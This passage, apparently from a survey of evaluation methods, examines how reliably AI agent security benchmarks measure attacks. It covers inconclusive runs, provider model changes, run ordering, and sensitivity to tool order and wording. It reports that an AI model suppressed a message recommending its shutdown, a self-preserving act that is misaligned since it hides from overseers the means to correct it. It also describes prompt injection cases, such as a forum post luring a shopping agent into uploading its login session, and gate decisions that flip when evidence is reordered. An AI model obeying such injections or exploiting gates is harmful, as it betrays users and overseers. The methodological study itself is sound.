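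Resetting to an empty environment makes a test less realistic, because people's real mailboxes and browsers are full of old material. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (Malla and Siby, 2026) tested web agents with one browser profile kept across runs, so that it would contain saved passwords, cookies and a browsing history, like a computer in long use. But the history may also include the attacker's page from the previous run. Restoring a saved copy of a filled profile before each run would avoid this and keep the realism.

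Replaying recorded replies gives tighter control. *Chronicle* (2026), a tool for retesting agents after a change, stores every reply from the model and the tools and can play any of them back. When it played back all the replies, 20 replays were bit-for-bit identical, but no model ran, so this tests only the surrounding software. Running the model live with recorded tool replies tests the agent until it makes a call that is not in the recording, at which point the harness must stop, make up a reply or contact the real tool. Recordings therefore work best for a stretch that all runs share, as when Jia and colleagues replayed episodes up to the planted instruction and then let the agent continue.

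A replay may also contact outside systems that its user doesn't expect it to. *NovaFabric* (2026) replayed ten runs with its recording system, and none called a live model. It then found that the replay used stored replies only for the model and sent every tool call to the live environment. One replayed program tried to connect to the real server and timed out. If the original agent had sent an email, this kind of replay could send it again.

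Simulated tools can answer any call, but the quality of their answers depends on their code. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, compared the descriptions and messages that simulated tools give the agent with what the code does. In MedAgentBench, a test with simulated medical records, the tool returns the message "executed successfully" for each new entry. The grader relies on that message, even though the code never changes a record. In the security benchmark AgentDojo, at least 5 of the 25 tools that change the environment depart from their descriptions. According to one description, a canceled appointment will no longer appear in the calendar, but the listing tools still show it. Defects like these are the same in every run, so replication does not reveal them.

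Live tools avoid such errors but bring back the problems of changing content and published answers. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) points out that looking things up is part of the ability under test in live-web tasks, so cutting off the network leaves that part untested. The choice between simulated and live tools should depend on the claim the evaluation is meant to support. A resettable simulation suits a comparison of two defenses, because both face the same conditions and the tester can repeat them. An estimate of how often attacks succeed in actual use also needs some runs with live tools.

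### Failed runs and the third verdict

Some runs end without measuring anything about the agent. Agent Security Bench has only two verdicts, attack succeeded and attack failed, so it counts these runs as failed attacks. Bounite and Iklassov ran into this problem by accident. The benchmark's software opens each conversation with two system messages, but the input formats of Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3.5-9B allow only one. In four runs, the server rejected all 400 requests before they reached a model, and each time the benchmark reported an attack success rate (ASR) of 0%.

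Bounite and Iklassov add a third verdict, "inconclusive", for runs that end in a server error, a rejected request, a software crash or a reply cut off before any action. A run in which the agent received the request and chose not to act still counts as a failed attack. They calculate the attack success rate (ASR) from the conclusive runs only.

| Runs on Agent Security Bench | Cases | Inconclusive | ASR with two verdicts | ASR with three verdicts |
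|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B, two runs | 800 | 100% | 0% | Not measured |
| Qwen3.5-9B, two runs | 800 | 100% | 0% | Not measured |
| K2-Horizon-375B, four partial runs | 464 | 100% | 0% | Not measured |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B with delimiters, one run | 400 | 17.8% | 30.0% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, one run | 400 | 4.0% | 18.0% | 18.8% |

Failed requests are harder to notice when most cases in a run work, as happened with Mistral-Nemo-12B. The delimiters defense puts markers around the user's task so that the model can distinguish it from other text. With two verdicts, the ASR was 30.0% with the defense and 30.5% without it, which suggests that the markers make no difference. But the server had rejected 64 to 71 of the 400 cases in the defended runs, compared with 4 without the defense. On the 320 cases that reached the model in all four runs, the ASR was 35.6% with the defense and 30.3%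 without it. The markers seem to have made the agent more vulnerable, which the rejected requests had hidden. The increase did not pass the researchers' strictest test, which allows for the worst effect that a different order of tools might have, but the ASR was higher with the defense for every combination of the two orders they tried.

Leaving out failed cases can itself bias a comparison. If a share q of the cases fails, then

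ASR over all cases = (1 − q) × ASR of measured cases + q × ASR that the failed cases would have had

Dropping the failed cases amounts to assuming that the two ASRs on the right are equal. In an invented example, the office assistant faces 400 attacks, 300 in cases with short emails and 100 in cases with long ones. Attacks succeed in 20% of the short-email cases and 60% of the long-email cases, so the overall ASR is 30%. A useless defense adds so much text to the prompt that every long-email case exceeds the model's input limit and crashes. Counting the crashes as failed attacks gives the defended agent an ASR of 15%. Dropping them gives 20%, which still looks like a 10-point improvement.

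The remedy is to compare the agents only on the cases that ran for both. Each then has an ASR of 20%, and the defense correctly appears to have no effect, but the result covers only short emails. Bounite and Iklassov's 320 cases have the same limitation, because they leave out the cases that the input format rejected.

A tester can bound the effect of the missing cases by counting them all as failed attacks, then all as successful ones. In the defended Mistral-Nemo-12B run in the table, 120 attacks succeeded and 71 cases were inconclusive, so the ASR over all 400 cases lies between 120/400 (30.0%) and 191/400 (47.8%). For the undefended agent, with about 122 successes and 4 rejections, the range is only 30.5% to 31.5%. On this run alone, the defense could have changed the ASR by anything from a decrease of 1.5 points to an increase of about 17 points.

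The tester also has to decide which failures are the agent's own. Anthropic treated a container killed for using too much memory as an infrastructure error. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents speed up programs, scores the same event as the agent's failure. Both rules are reasonable in their setting. A crash is weak evidence about the agent when the memory limit leaves no room for a brief spike, but staying within a generous limit that is known in advance is part of the task. *Accelerate Bench* replaces runs that the infrastructure interrupted and selects the runs that count by completion time and status, never by score.

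*InfraBench* (2026), in which agents repair computer networks and servers, allows a retry only if the setup fails before the agent starts work. Otherwise an agent could get a second attempt by breaking its own environment. If the damage stops the scoring program from running, the attempt scores zero. This is a cautious choice in a test of ability, but in a security test it would count the run as a failed attack and make the agent look safer. Someone who wants a defense to look good would then benefit if the defense made requests fail.

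Infrastructure failures can be common. *Benchmarks as Software* excluded about 27% of all runs from its analysis of Terminal-Bench results because of them. The rules for exclusion should therefore be set before anyone sees the results. *ETA* (2026), a paper on agents for physical tasks, requires this and also discards both runs of a pair if a fault may have affected either one. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) instead counts every unscored run as unsuccessful in its paired analysis, but never as a refusal or as a decision by the agent to hold back. It also reports coverage, the share of planned runs that received a score. Coverage was 99.47% in its additional experiments, which is so high that the choice of rule can hardly change the result.

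### Checking that the attack reached the agent

A run can finish without errors and still not test security if the agent never sees the attack. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, audited a prompt injection benchmark with 43 attacks. The harness planted an attack only if the description of its location matched one of four fixed phrases. Otherwise it skipped the attack without warning. As a result, 39 of the attacks never entered the environment, yet the benchmark counted them as attempts.

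Missing attacks would normally lower the ASR, but the benchmark had reported 62.8% for a small Llama model. A second fault raised the figure. The scorer recorded a success whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted it to use, even if it did so for the user's own request. On 258 recorded runs, this rule gave an ASR of 21.7%, compared with 1.2% when Shaw also checked what the agent had done with the tool.

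With both faults repaired, none of the 43 attacks succeeded against the Llama model. The model had opened the material containing the attack in 41 cases, so this zero reflects the agent's behavior, unlike the zero from the rejected requests. The sample is still small, so the result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 8%, and Shaw had not adapted the attacks to the model. The repaired harness will not start if the place for an attack does not exist, if the user's task gives the agent no reason to read it, or if the condition for success could never be met.

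Checks before the run cannot guarantee that the agent will encounter the hazard, because the agent chooses its own path. In *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026), some email tasks present their hazard only after the agent has written to another person, so an agent that writes to nobody never encounters it. The harness therefore also has to search each trajectory for the attack text. Malla and Siby did this in a test that shows a shopping agent a staged error at the checkout. When the agent looks for help in a forum, it can find an attacker's post telling it to upload its login session. With GPT-5.2, the attack succeeded in 61% of runs. In another 21%, the agent never saw the post and gave no warning, and the researchers labeled these runs inconclusive. Among runs that did reach the post, the attack succeeded in 77%, which is consistent with the overall rate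 (0.79 × 0.77 ≈ 0.61).

The ASR among exposed runs can understate a defense's benefit, because it leaves out runs in which the defense kept the agent from reaching the attack. When Malla and Siby added security instructions to the prompt, most of the models, working as single agents, reached the attacker's post in only 25% to 50% of runs. But not every unexposed run was a success for the defense, because some agents had given up at the checkout error. The researchers therefore count an unexposed run as resistance if the agent explicitly warned about the attack. In another of their tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never reached the page with the main attack, and in 92% of runs it stopped with a warning on the way there. Dropping the unexposed runs would have removed all these successes. Under this rule, an agent that avoids a suspicious page without saying why still gets no credit, so a comparison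 of defenses needs the overall ASR, the exposure rate and the ASR among exposed runs for each agent.

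## Time of run

A full reset gives the office assistant the same mailbox in every run, but the runs still happen at different times. A few hundred runs can take days, during which the load on the provider's servers rises and falls, engineers install new software, and the company may replace the model. If the tester runs the undefended agent on Monday and the agent with the email filter on Friday, any of these changes can look like an effect of the filter.

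Scores can vary over time in three ways. They can follow a cycle, such as the working day or the week. They can change suddenly, for example when a provider updates a model but keeps its name. They can also drift slowly in one direction. These patterns call for different precautions. Spreading runs over a whole week averages out a weekly cycle, but it also gives the provider more time to change something.

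### Cycles within the day and the week

The most detailed search for such cycles is *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance and Its Implications* (Tschisgale and Wulff, 2026). From August 5 to October 31, 2025, Tschisgale and Wulff gave one dated version of GPT-4o the same multiple-choice physics question ten times every three hours, keeping the prompt and temperature fixed. The question has four statements about batteries and bulbs, and the model earned 0.25 for each one it judged correctly. The mean score over 6,930 queries was 0.632, with no significant trend over time.

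Tschisgale and Wulff averaged each group of ten answers and applied Fourier analysis, which breaks a series of measurements into waves of different lengths. Six wavelengths stood out and together accounted for 20.3% of the variance of the averaged series. The six fitted waves combined had a peak-to-peak swing of 0.139 on the scale from 0 to 1. If the swing is real, a tester who always measures at the same hour could be off by several percentage points.

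None of the six waves was exactly 24 hours long. Two lay on either side, at 21.0 and 30.9 hours. The researchers' explanation is a daily rhythm whose strength changes over the week. Multiplying a daily wave by a weekly one, with t in days, gives

cos(2πt) × cos(2πt/7) = ½ cos(2πt × 8/7) + ½ cos(2πt × 6/7)

which is the sum of a 21-hour wave and a 28-hour wave. The first matches the data, but the second is almost three hours off. Tschisgale and Wulff attribute the gap to the limited resolution of their analysis.

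Judging by the study's own numbers, most of the 20.3% may be noise. Single answers had a standard deviation of 0.260, so averages of ten would have a variance of about 0.260²/10 = 0.0068 even if the time of day made no difference. The total variance of the averaged series, worked back from the strength of the six waves, is about 0.0069, which leaves very little for a real cycle. The significance threshold was also lenient, because it allowed a 5% chance of a false peak at each wavelength. With about 88 wavelengths, chance alone would produce roughly four false peaks, and the analysis found six peaks in total.

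The study also covers only one question and one older model, and it does not establish a cause. Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that providers may switch to cheaper, lower-quality processing when demand is high. In a September 2025 statement quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), Anthropic said that it never lowers quality because of demand or the time of day, and blamed recent complaints on three infrastructure bugs. Demand does affect batch sizes and therefore rounding, but there is no obvious reason for different rounding to make answers worse on average.

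In a smaller test with agents, average results were fairly stable from day to day. Diefenbacher, Hallin and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Discovery*, had a team of GPT-4.1 agents search simulated particle-collider data for signs of a new particle. They repeated this on five days, including a weekend. Replies came faster at the weekend, presumably because fewer people were using the service. Five runs failed on Monday and four on Wednesday, which the researchers consider normal fluctuation.

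With 16 runs per day, however, this test could easily miss a swing as large as the one reported for GPT-4o. If about 20% of runs fail, the difference between two days' failure rates has a standard error of 14 percentage points. The faster weekend replies could also affect scores in a harness with a time limit.

### Sudden changes behind an unchanged name

The evidence for sudden changes is much better. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) reports that since October 8, 2026, Google has routed requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. An evaluation of Gemini 3.7 Flash that ran from October 1 to October 15 would have tested two models under one name. Google documented the substitution, but a tester could have missed the notice.

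The software around a model can change as well. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt of its coding agent, Claude Code, to make replies shorter. The company found that the instruction hurt coding quality and removed it on April 20. An evaluation of Claude Code during those four days measured a version of the agent that is no longer in use.

The system serving a dated version of a model can still change. OpenAI has attached a code called the system fingerprint to some replies, which is meant to identify the server configuration that produced them. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, sent one fixed prompt to six OpenAI model names over two months and collected 11,600 codes for each name. They found between 37 and 223 different codes per name. The dated GPT-4o version in the physics test had 129, and the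 most common one appeared in only 10% of its replies. Many of these configurations may behave almost identically, so a new code alone is weak evidence that the model's behavior has changed. OpenAI now marks the fingerprint field as deprecated.

A better alarm looks at what the model does. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" to an endpoint (the address at which a provider offers a model) and ask for one token in reply. Some endpoints also return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens, which are the logarithms of the probabilities from which the model samples. These contain more information than the token itself, but they fluctuate slightly between identical requests. The researchers therefore collect several replies from each of two periods and calculate

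S = (1/n) Σ |average log probability of token i before − average after|

where the sum runs over the n tokens that appear in the replies. Suppose there are two tokens. The average for one moves from −0.5 to −0.8 and the average for the other from −1.2 to −1.3, so S is (0.3 + 0.1)/2 = 0.2.

A permutation test shows whether 0.2 is unusually large. A program pools the replies from both periods, then repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes and recalculates S. If the endpoint has not changed, the real split should give an S typical of the random splits. If only 3 of 1,000 random splits give an S of 0.2 or more, the p-value is 0.003, and the tester concludes that the endpoint has changed.

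Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 altered copies of five small models. A comparison with an altered copy gave a higher S than a comparison with the original in about 92% of cases. Repeatedly asking 100 algebra questions achieved 88%, but hourly checks would cost an estimated $332 a year, compared with 14 cents for the method.

They then monitored 189 real endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. Nobody outside the companies knew when changes had happened, so the researchers used a strict rule instead of a p-value. They compared each 24-hour window with the next and flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and 34 of those changes were on open-weight models. Two of the providers they asked, Lambda and Nebius, declined to give details, though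 Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

The 37 changes average 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, there is about a 3% chance of a change during a two-week evaluation. For endpoints at Fireworks, which had 2.2 changes per year, the chance is about 8%. The strict rule probably missed smaller changes, so the true rates may be higher. However, a shift in the log probabilities after the letter "x" would not necessarily change any verdict in a security test. One of the 37 seems to have been only a change in how the provider converted tokens to text.

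The researchers flagged no changes in the dated GPT-4o version between June and December 2025, a period that includes the whole physics test. A sudden change is therefore unlikely to explain the variation in that test, but this is little evidence for or against daily cycles, because they largely average out within a 24-hour window.

Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return log probabilities. For the others, *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares replies. It sends 800 short requests from a fixed set of prompts every few hours, converts the replies to numerical vectors and applies a permutation test to the distances between them. In trials on the researchers' own server, it detected a new model, different serving software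 and coarser rounding at the next check, but took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. In December 2025, the system flagged a change at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to another hardware supplier after a machine failed.

### Slow drift

Drift is harder to establish, because a difference between two measurements taken far apart could also come from a sudden change in between. Facchini asked the same dated version of GPT-4.1 in September 2025 and again in September 2026 how much to invest in a startup, varying only the founder's name and university. The prompts were identical in both rounds, which had 5,400 calls each. The overall pattern of nine biases differed between rounds (p = 0.005). The advantage of founders from elite universities shrank from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and an advantage for French names disappeared. None of the nine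 differences was individually significant under the strictest test.

Facchini repeated the test five weeks after the second round to learn how much the model varies over a short time. The elite-university advantage was almost unchanged at 0.38, so the difference over a year is probably more than ordinary variation between runs. But the provider could have changed something in a single day that year, or a little every month.

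Conditions may still change gradually during an agent evaluation. A provider may move its traffic to new machines over several weeks, and the websites that a live agent reads change continually.

### When the server and the test condition change together

Recording which server handled each run does not separate the server's effect from the condition's if the runs are badly ordered. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) measured how often GPT-4.1-nano called a file-deletion tool when an instruction conflicted with a rule in its memory. The replies came from three groups of servers, identified by their system fingerprints, with deletion rates of 33.4%, 36.7% and 80.5%. Each of the experiment's 11 conditions ran on only one group, so server and condition are confounded, and the data cannot show whether the third group of servers was less safe.

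Leong reports one matched comparison, for another model, GPT-4.1. Under the same condition, it deleted files in 16 of 74 runs on one group of servers and 1 of 126 on another. Testers usually cannot choose the server group, but they can avoid finishing one condition before starting the next.

### Choosing the order of runs

Let A be the undefended agent and B the agent with the email filter. The filter has no effect, but the chance of a successful attack rises by 1 percentage point from each run to the next because of steady drift. With two runs per agent, the bias depends on the order:

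| Order | Average drift in A's runs | Average drift in B's runs | Bias in B − A |
|---|---|---|---|
| AABB | (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 | (2 + 3)/2 = 2.5 | 2 points |
| ABAB | (0 + 2)/2 = 1 | (1 + 3)/2 = 2 | 1 point |
| ABBA | (0 + 3)/2 = 1.5 | (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5 | 0 points |

In general, the bias is the drift per run multiplied by the difference between the average positions of B and A in the sequence. In a longer evaluation, simple alternation removes most of it. Suppose each agent has 100 runs and the drift is 0.05 points per run, or about 10 points overall. Running all of A before all of B gives a bias of 5 points, while alternating them gives 0.05 points.

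ABBA cancels drift only if the drift follows a straight line. If the drift accelerates, so that the four runs shift by 0, 1, 4 and 9 points, A's average shifts by 4.5 points and B's by 2.5, which biases the difference B − A by −2 points. A cycle can be worse, because repeating the pattern does not remove the bias. If the tester starts a run every six hours from midnight in the order ABBA, A always runs at midnight and 6 p.m. and B always runs at 6 a.m. and noon. Any difference between those hours then biases the comparison between A and B.

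To reduce these effects, the tester can randomize the order of the agents within short blocks of time. The tester runs both agents on the same test case, one immediately after the other, and tosses a coin for each pair to decide which goes first. A daily cycle then affects both agents almost equally, and the order of the agents cannot consistently match the cycle. The steady drift of 0.05 points favors A in some pairs and B in others, so its typical effect on the comparison over 100 pairs is only 0.005 points. Shuffling all 200 runs without pairing them would also avoid a systematic bias, but one agent could by chance get more of the late runs, and the typical error would be about 0.4 points.

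Short blocks also limit the effect of a sudden change. If an update raises the chance of a successful attack by 20 percentage points for both agents, it can fall between the two runs of at most one pair, so it changes the average difference across 100 pairs by at most 0.2 points. In a test that runs all of A before B, the same update could change the difference by 20 points if it came at the switch.

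In October 2026, Leong repeated one of the experiments with full shuffling, running all 16,800 trials in a single random order so that no condition had a period to itself. Of 80 results, only one differed from the original by more than its 95% margin of error. The original order therefore probably had little effect on the results of that experiment, but Leong could not have known this without repeating it.

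A comparison within short blocks can be fair even if the whole test takes only one afternoon. An estimate of the ASR itself needs measurements over a longer period, because the ASR may depend on when the tester measures it. Tschisgale and Wulff recommend evenly spaced measurements over at least one full week, with several repetitions each time. Their evidence for a weekly cycle is weak, but the precaution takes little effort, and the tester can follow it by spreading the pairs over the week.

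### Reference runs

Random order protects the comparison from a change during the evaluation, but it does not show whether one happened. To detect a change, the tester needs a reference test, which is a fixed set of cases run with the same agent and settings at regular intervals from the start of the evaluation to the end. In the email example, the tester could run the undefended assistant on the same 100 attacks every day.

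The reference test is itself noisy. If two ordinary reruns disagree on 14% of the cases, as Bounite and Iklassov found for Gemini 3.8 Flash on one benchmark, the difference between two days' ASRs has a standard deviation of √(0.14/100), or 3.7 points. Only a day-to-day change of more than about 7 points would stand out from this noise. A log probability check can detect much smaller changes but does not show whether they affect security, so the two tests complement each other.

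Frequent checks also produce false alarms. Sixty daily comparisons at the usual 5% significance level would produce about three false alarms even if nothing had changed. Leshin and colleagues avoid this by accumulating evidence across checks and declaring a change only when the total passes a threshold. After they declare a change, the latest check becomes the new baseline.

If the reference results change, the tester can split the evaluation at the date of the change and compare the agents within each period. This works only if both agents ran throughout, which the short blocks ensure. The filter may help with the old version of the model but not the new one, in which case the overall average is accurate for neither. For every run, the harness should record the time, the requested model name and any version information returned. Facchini's 2025 data did not include the name of the model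 that actually replied, so an unannounced substitution could still explain the changed biases.

An open-weight model on the tester's own machine is a useful second reference, because its weights cannot change unnoticed. If its scores change when the hosted model's do, the cause is more likely to be the harness or a live website than the provider.

A reference test can only detect changes that affect its cases. When users began complaining about Claude Code in early 2026, Anthropic's evaluations did not at first reproduce the problems, which the company later traced to its own changes. The reference cases should therefore resemble those in the evaluation, including long runs with many tool calls.

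## Order and wording of prompts, tools and evidence

Even if the tester runs the office assistant a hundred times over a week, every run lists the tools in the same order and words the user's request in the same way, because the harness fixes both. If another order would have doubled the ASR, the tester cannot learn this from the reruns. A choice fixed in code or text can shift every run in the same direction without widening the spread of the results.

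### From a hash seed to a verdict

Agent Security Bench may show an agent the same three tools in a different order each time the program starts. For each case, the harness puts the names of the agent's two normal tools and the attacker's tool in a Python set, which is unordered, and then turns the set into a list. The order of the list depends on the names' hashes, which are numbers that Python computes from the text and a random seed. Python picks a new seed each time it starts, and the benchmark doesn't fix the seed to prevent this.

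Bounite and Iklassov set the seed themselves and ran the agents on a server where exact repeats gave identical verdicts. Two seeds gave different verdicts on 59 of the 400 cases. In one of them, Llama-3.1-8B acts as a psychological counselor and the attacker's tool is named DiagnosisManipulation. The attack failed with the seed that put this tool last in the list and succeeded with the seed that put it first.

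The two seeds that differed most disagreed on 17% of the verdicts, also for Llama-3.1-8B. Its ASR varied by only 5 points across five seeds because most of the changes canceled out. For Gemma-3-27B, two seeds disagreed on 7% of the cases but produced the same ASR, 8.2%.

The evidence suggests that the seed affected the verdicts only through the tool order. Bounite and Iklassov made 20,770 comparisons, each of one case under two seeds. The verdict differed in 1,313 of the 15,331 comparisons where the seeds produced different tool orders, and in none of the 5,439 where they happened to produce the same order. InjecAgent, another prompt injection benchmark, served as a negative control because it lists its tools in a fixed order. Changing its seed changed none of 397 verdicts.

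On AgentDojo, the seed affects the order of simulated participants in only 35 of 726 cases, and Llama-3.1-8B's result changed in 6 of those. With the hosted Gemini models, ordinary reruns on Agent Security Bench already changed so many verdicts that the researchers could not isolate the seed's effect.

### Sorting the tool list

Sorting the tool list gives every run the same order whatever the seed, but it creates a bias on this benchmark. All the attacker tools have names with capital letters, like DiagnosisManipulation, while the normal tools have lowercase names with underscores. Standard sorting puts capitals before lowercase letters, so the attacker's tool always comes first, or last if the sort is reversed.

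| Agent | Verdicts changed between two seeds (average) | Range of ASR across seeds (points) | ASR with attacker's tool last | ASR with attacker's tool first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.2% | 5.0 | 29.5% | 48.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.0% | 1.8 | 18.8% | 25.2% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 5.1% | 2.5 | 29.1% | 35.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9.5% | 1.8 | 60.2% | 62.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 6.0% | 2.5 | 8.2% | 10.0% |
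| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.5% | 1.5 | 21.2% | 20.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.3% | 1.5 | 11.0% | 9.0% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, 193 of the 400 attacks succeeded when the tools were sorted so that the attacker's tool came first, compared with 118 under the other sorted order, a difference of 18.8 percentage points. The verdict differed between the two sorted lists in 93 cases, and in 84 of these the attack succeeded only when the attacker's tool came first. Changing the seed hardly affects the attack success rate because it moves the attacker's tool up the list in some cases and down in others, whereas sorting moves it to the same place in every case.

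The rises for both Llama models remain significant when the test treats the benchmark's ten scenarios, rather than its 400 cases, as the independent units, but the rise for Mistral-Nemo-12B does not. Qwen3-32B is also sensitive to order, and many of its verdicts change with the seed, but putting the attacker's tool first helps the attack in some cases and hurts it in nearly as many others.

Tool order also affects comparisons between agents. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B look equally vulnerable when the attacker's tool is last, but Llama-3.1-8B looks about 12.6 points worse when it is first. Two other pairs of agents swap ranks. Simply sorting the tool list could therefore determine which agent looks safer, and reruns with the same order would reproduce the result.

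Models also favor early positions without an attack. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP* (2026) gave five models two tools for placing an order. When the tools differed only in their names or their servers' names, all five models picked the first-listed tool in 92% to 100% of trials. But a strong preference could outweigh position. The GPT model chose a tool with separate top-level parameters in 97% of trials, regardless of where it was listed.

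The direction of position bias can depend on what the listings contain. In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), when the listings were identical, coming first raised a tool's share of choices by 72 points for two models. But when one listing praised a tool whose numeric limit was too small for the request, one of these models strongly favored the second position. A tester therefore can't correct for position by subtracting a fixed number of points. A better method, used in *BiasBusters* (2025) for groups of five interchangeable tools, is to run each request five times and rotate the list so that every tool appears once in every position.

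### The order of a judge's evidence

Some systems place a second language model, called a gate, between an agent and its tools. The gate receives each proposed action along with the policy and the conversation, then allows the action, blocks it or refers it to the user. A gate for the office assistant might check every outgoing email.

Bounite and Iklassov tested seven models as gates on 98 proposed actions from simulated customer conversations. They put the evidence for each proposal in a JSON object, where the order of the named parts has no meaning, and then shuffled the parts without changing their content. Six of the seven models changed their decision on at least 17% of the proposals.

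| Judge | Orders tried | Proposals with different decisions across orders | Proposals with different decisions across identical repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 7 | 7 of 98 | 1 of 98 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 11 | 17 of 98 | 0 of 98 |
| K2-Horizon-375B | 9 | 25 of 98 | 4 of 97 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11 | 64 of 98 | 0 of 98 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 11 | 87 of 98 | 2 of 98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 88 of 98 | 0 of 98 |
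| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 11 | 89 of 98 | 0 of 98 |

Gemini's figure is low partly because it was tested on only seven orders, but on the same seven, the other judges still changed their decisions on 13% to 85% of the proposals. Decisions under two random orders differed 3% of the time for Gemini and 7% to 47% of the time for the other judges.

When the steadier judges changed a decision, the change mattered more. For the top three in the table, every changed decision was between allowing the action and blocking it. Most changes by Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B were between allowing the action and asking the user.

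The party that wants an action approved often assembles the evidence, and could try several orders. Gemma-3-27B did not allow 41 of the proposals when the evidence was in the standard order, but it allowed 34 of those in at least one of ten shuffles. The proposals came without correct answers, so the experiment measured the judges' consistency but not their accuracy. It also did not test judges that score finished runs, which read similar evidence and may have the same weakness.

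### Rewording a request

Chen and colleagues compared the effects of rewording and rerunning on 150 single-turn tool-calling cases, using two Llama models and Gemini 3.5 Flash at temperature 0. Over ten reruns with the original wording, only one, three or four of the 150 cases ever changed their result, depending on the model. They then tested four small changes to each request: removing extra white space, putting labels around the text, adding a general instruction to use the tools when needed, and adding an instruction to answer with a tool call rather than prose.

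Average accuracy barely changed between the four versions, staying at 71% to 73% for Llama-3.1-8B, 82% for Llama-3.3-70B and 80% to 82% for Gemini. But Chen and colleagues report that the paired standard deviation, which measures how much matched results differ, was 11 to 58 times larger for rewording than for reruns. They conclude that testers should spend their budget on prompt variants rather than more reruns.

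That ratio compares two different quantities. The rewording figures (medians of 10 to 19 points) are differences on single cases, while the rerun figures (0.28 to 1.1 points) are differences between whole scores. If a share c of the cases changes, about equally in both directions, the standard deviation of the change is about √c for one case but only √(c/n) for the score on n independent cases.

With 150 cases, the second would be about 12 times smaller than the first even if rewording and rerunning had the same effect. The single-case figures for reruns in the paper's appendix allow a fair comparison. Rewording had roughly four times the effect of a rerun for the small Llama model and 1.7 times for Gemini, but no more effect than a rerun for the large Llama model. By the same formula, few results changed, since a standard deviation of 19 points corresponds to 0.19², or about 4% of the cases,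 and one of 10 points to 1%.

Light rewording of a one-step request therefore seems to matter little, but the format of a long conversation can matter more. Liu and colleagues gave models the same history either as separate messages in the model's usual format or as one long user message. Scores on multi-turn tasks were about 6 to 8 points higher with separate messages, a larger effect than they found for random seeds. Keeping the model's earlier reasoning in the history added another 2 to 5 points for reasoning models. A few system prompt instructions for multi-turn work helped one small model about as much as reinforcement learning did. A developer who changed the prompt and the training together could credit the training with the whole gain.

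### Renaming the attacker's tool

In a security test, the tester also has to decide how to word the attack. In *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks*, Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) measured how much that wording matters. They changed only what the agent reads and kept the task, the attacker's goal, the environment and the scoring rule the same. Many tools in Agent Security Bench have names like DNSPoisoning, which they replaced with neutral names like DNSConfiguration. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent used the tool and never refused.

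The ASR rose from 36.7% to 48.3% for GPT-5-mini (95% confidence interval for the increase, about 4 to 19 points) and from 20.9% to 34.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 (6 to 21 points). Changing only the formatting of a name, as in DNS_Poisoning, had no clear effect.

In a second benchmark, MCPTox, the attack is in a tool's description, and the original tool names are harmless words such as "fish" and "stone". Giving these tools threatening names lowered GPT-5-mini's ASR by 11.0 points. The new names were also longer and had more parts, so the researchers tested harmless names with the same length, number of tokens and capitalization. These lowered GPT-5-mini's ASR by 8.5 points, so most of the drop did not require a threatening word. The results for Haiku 4.5 were inconclusive, partly because its ASR was only 9% to begin with.

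Two of the MCPTox conditions were byte-for-byte identical, so any difference between their results is noise. Their estimated effects for GPT-5-mini were −1.0 and −3.1 points, so effects of 2 or 3 points in this experiment mean little. On AgentDojo, where the attack misuses an ordinary tool, giving that tool a threatening name changed GPT-4o-mini's attack success rate by −0.5 points (95% interval −3.7 to +2.5). Sensitivity to names evidently differs between benchmarks, but the models and attacks also differed, so the cause is unclear.

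### Misbehavior in reworded scenarios

Tests of deception and sabotage depend heavily on text, because a written scenario gives the agent its goals and its opportunity to misbehave. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), is the largest study of how such scenarios affect behavior. It ran 23 models in 11 environments and collected 628,653 samples. In one environment, the model sorts workplace messages for a chief executive and can suppress one that recommends shutting the model down. The study varied 12 features of the scenarios independently and at random, then estimated how much each changed the odds of misbehavior.

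Six features, such as a threat to replace the model, affect what the model could gain by misbehaving. The other six include the date, the amount of irrelevant text, the names of the tags around the model's reasoning, and several kinds of instructions. The two groups explained about equal shares of the behavior, but the second group is not all nuisance variation. It includes instructions not to act in ways that humans would disapprove of, which change what the model has been asked to do. These instructions, along with those about acting independently or consulting humans, had some of the largest effects in the study.

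The clearest nuisance factors had smaller or less consistent effects. Tag names made very little difference, although one tag that is common in published alignment tests had a small effect on the most capable models, perhaps because they have learned to associate it with being tested. Irrelevant text increased misbehavior in Anthropic's models, reduced it in Meta's and had almost no effect on Google's. A comparison between companies could therefore depend on how much irrelevant text the scenario happens to include.

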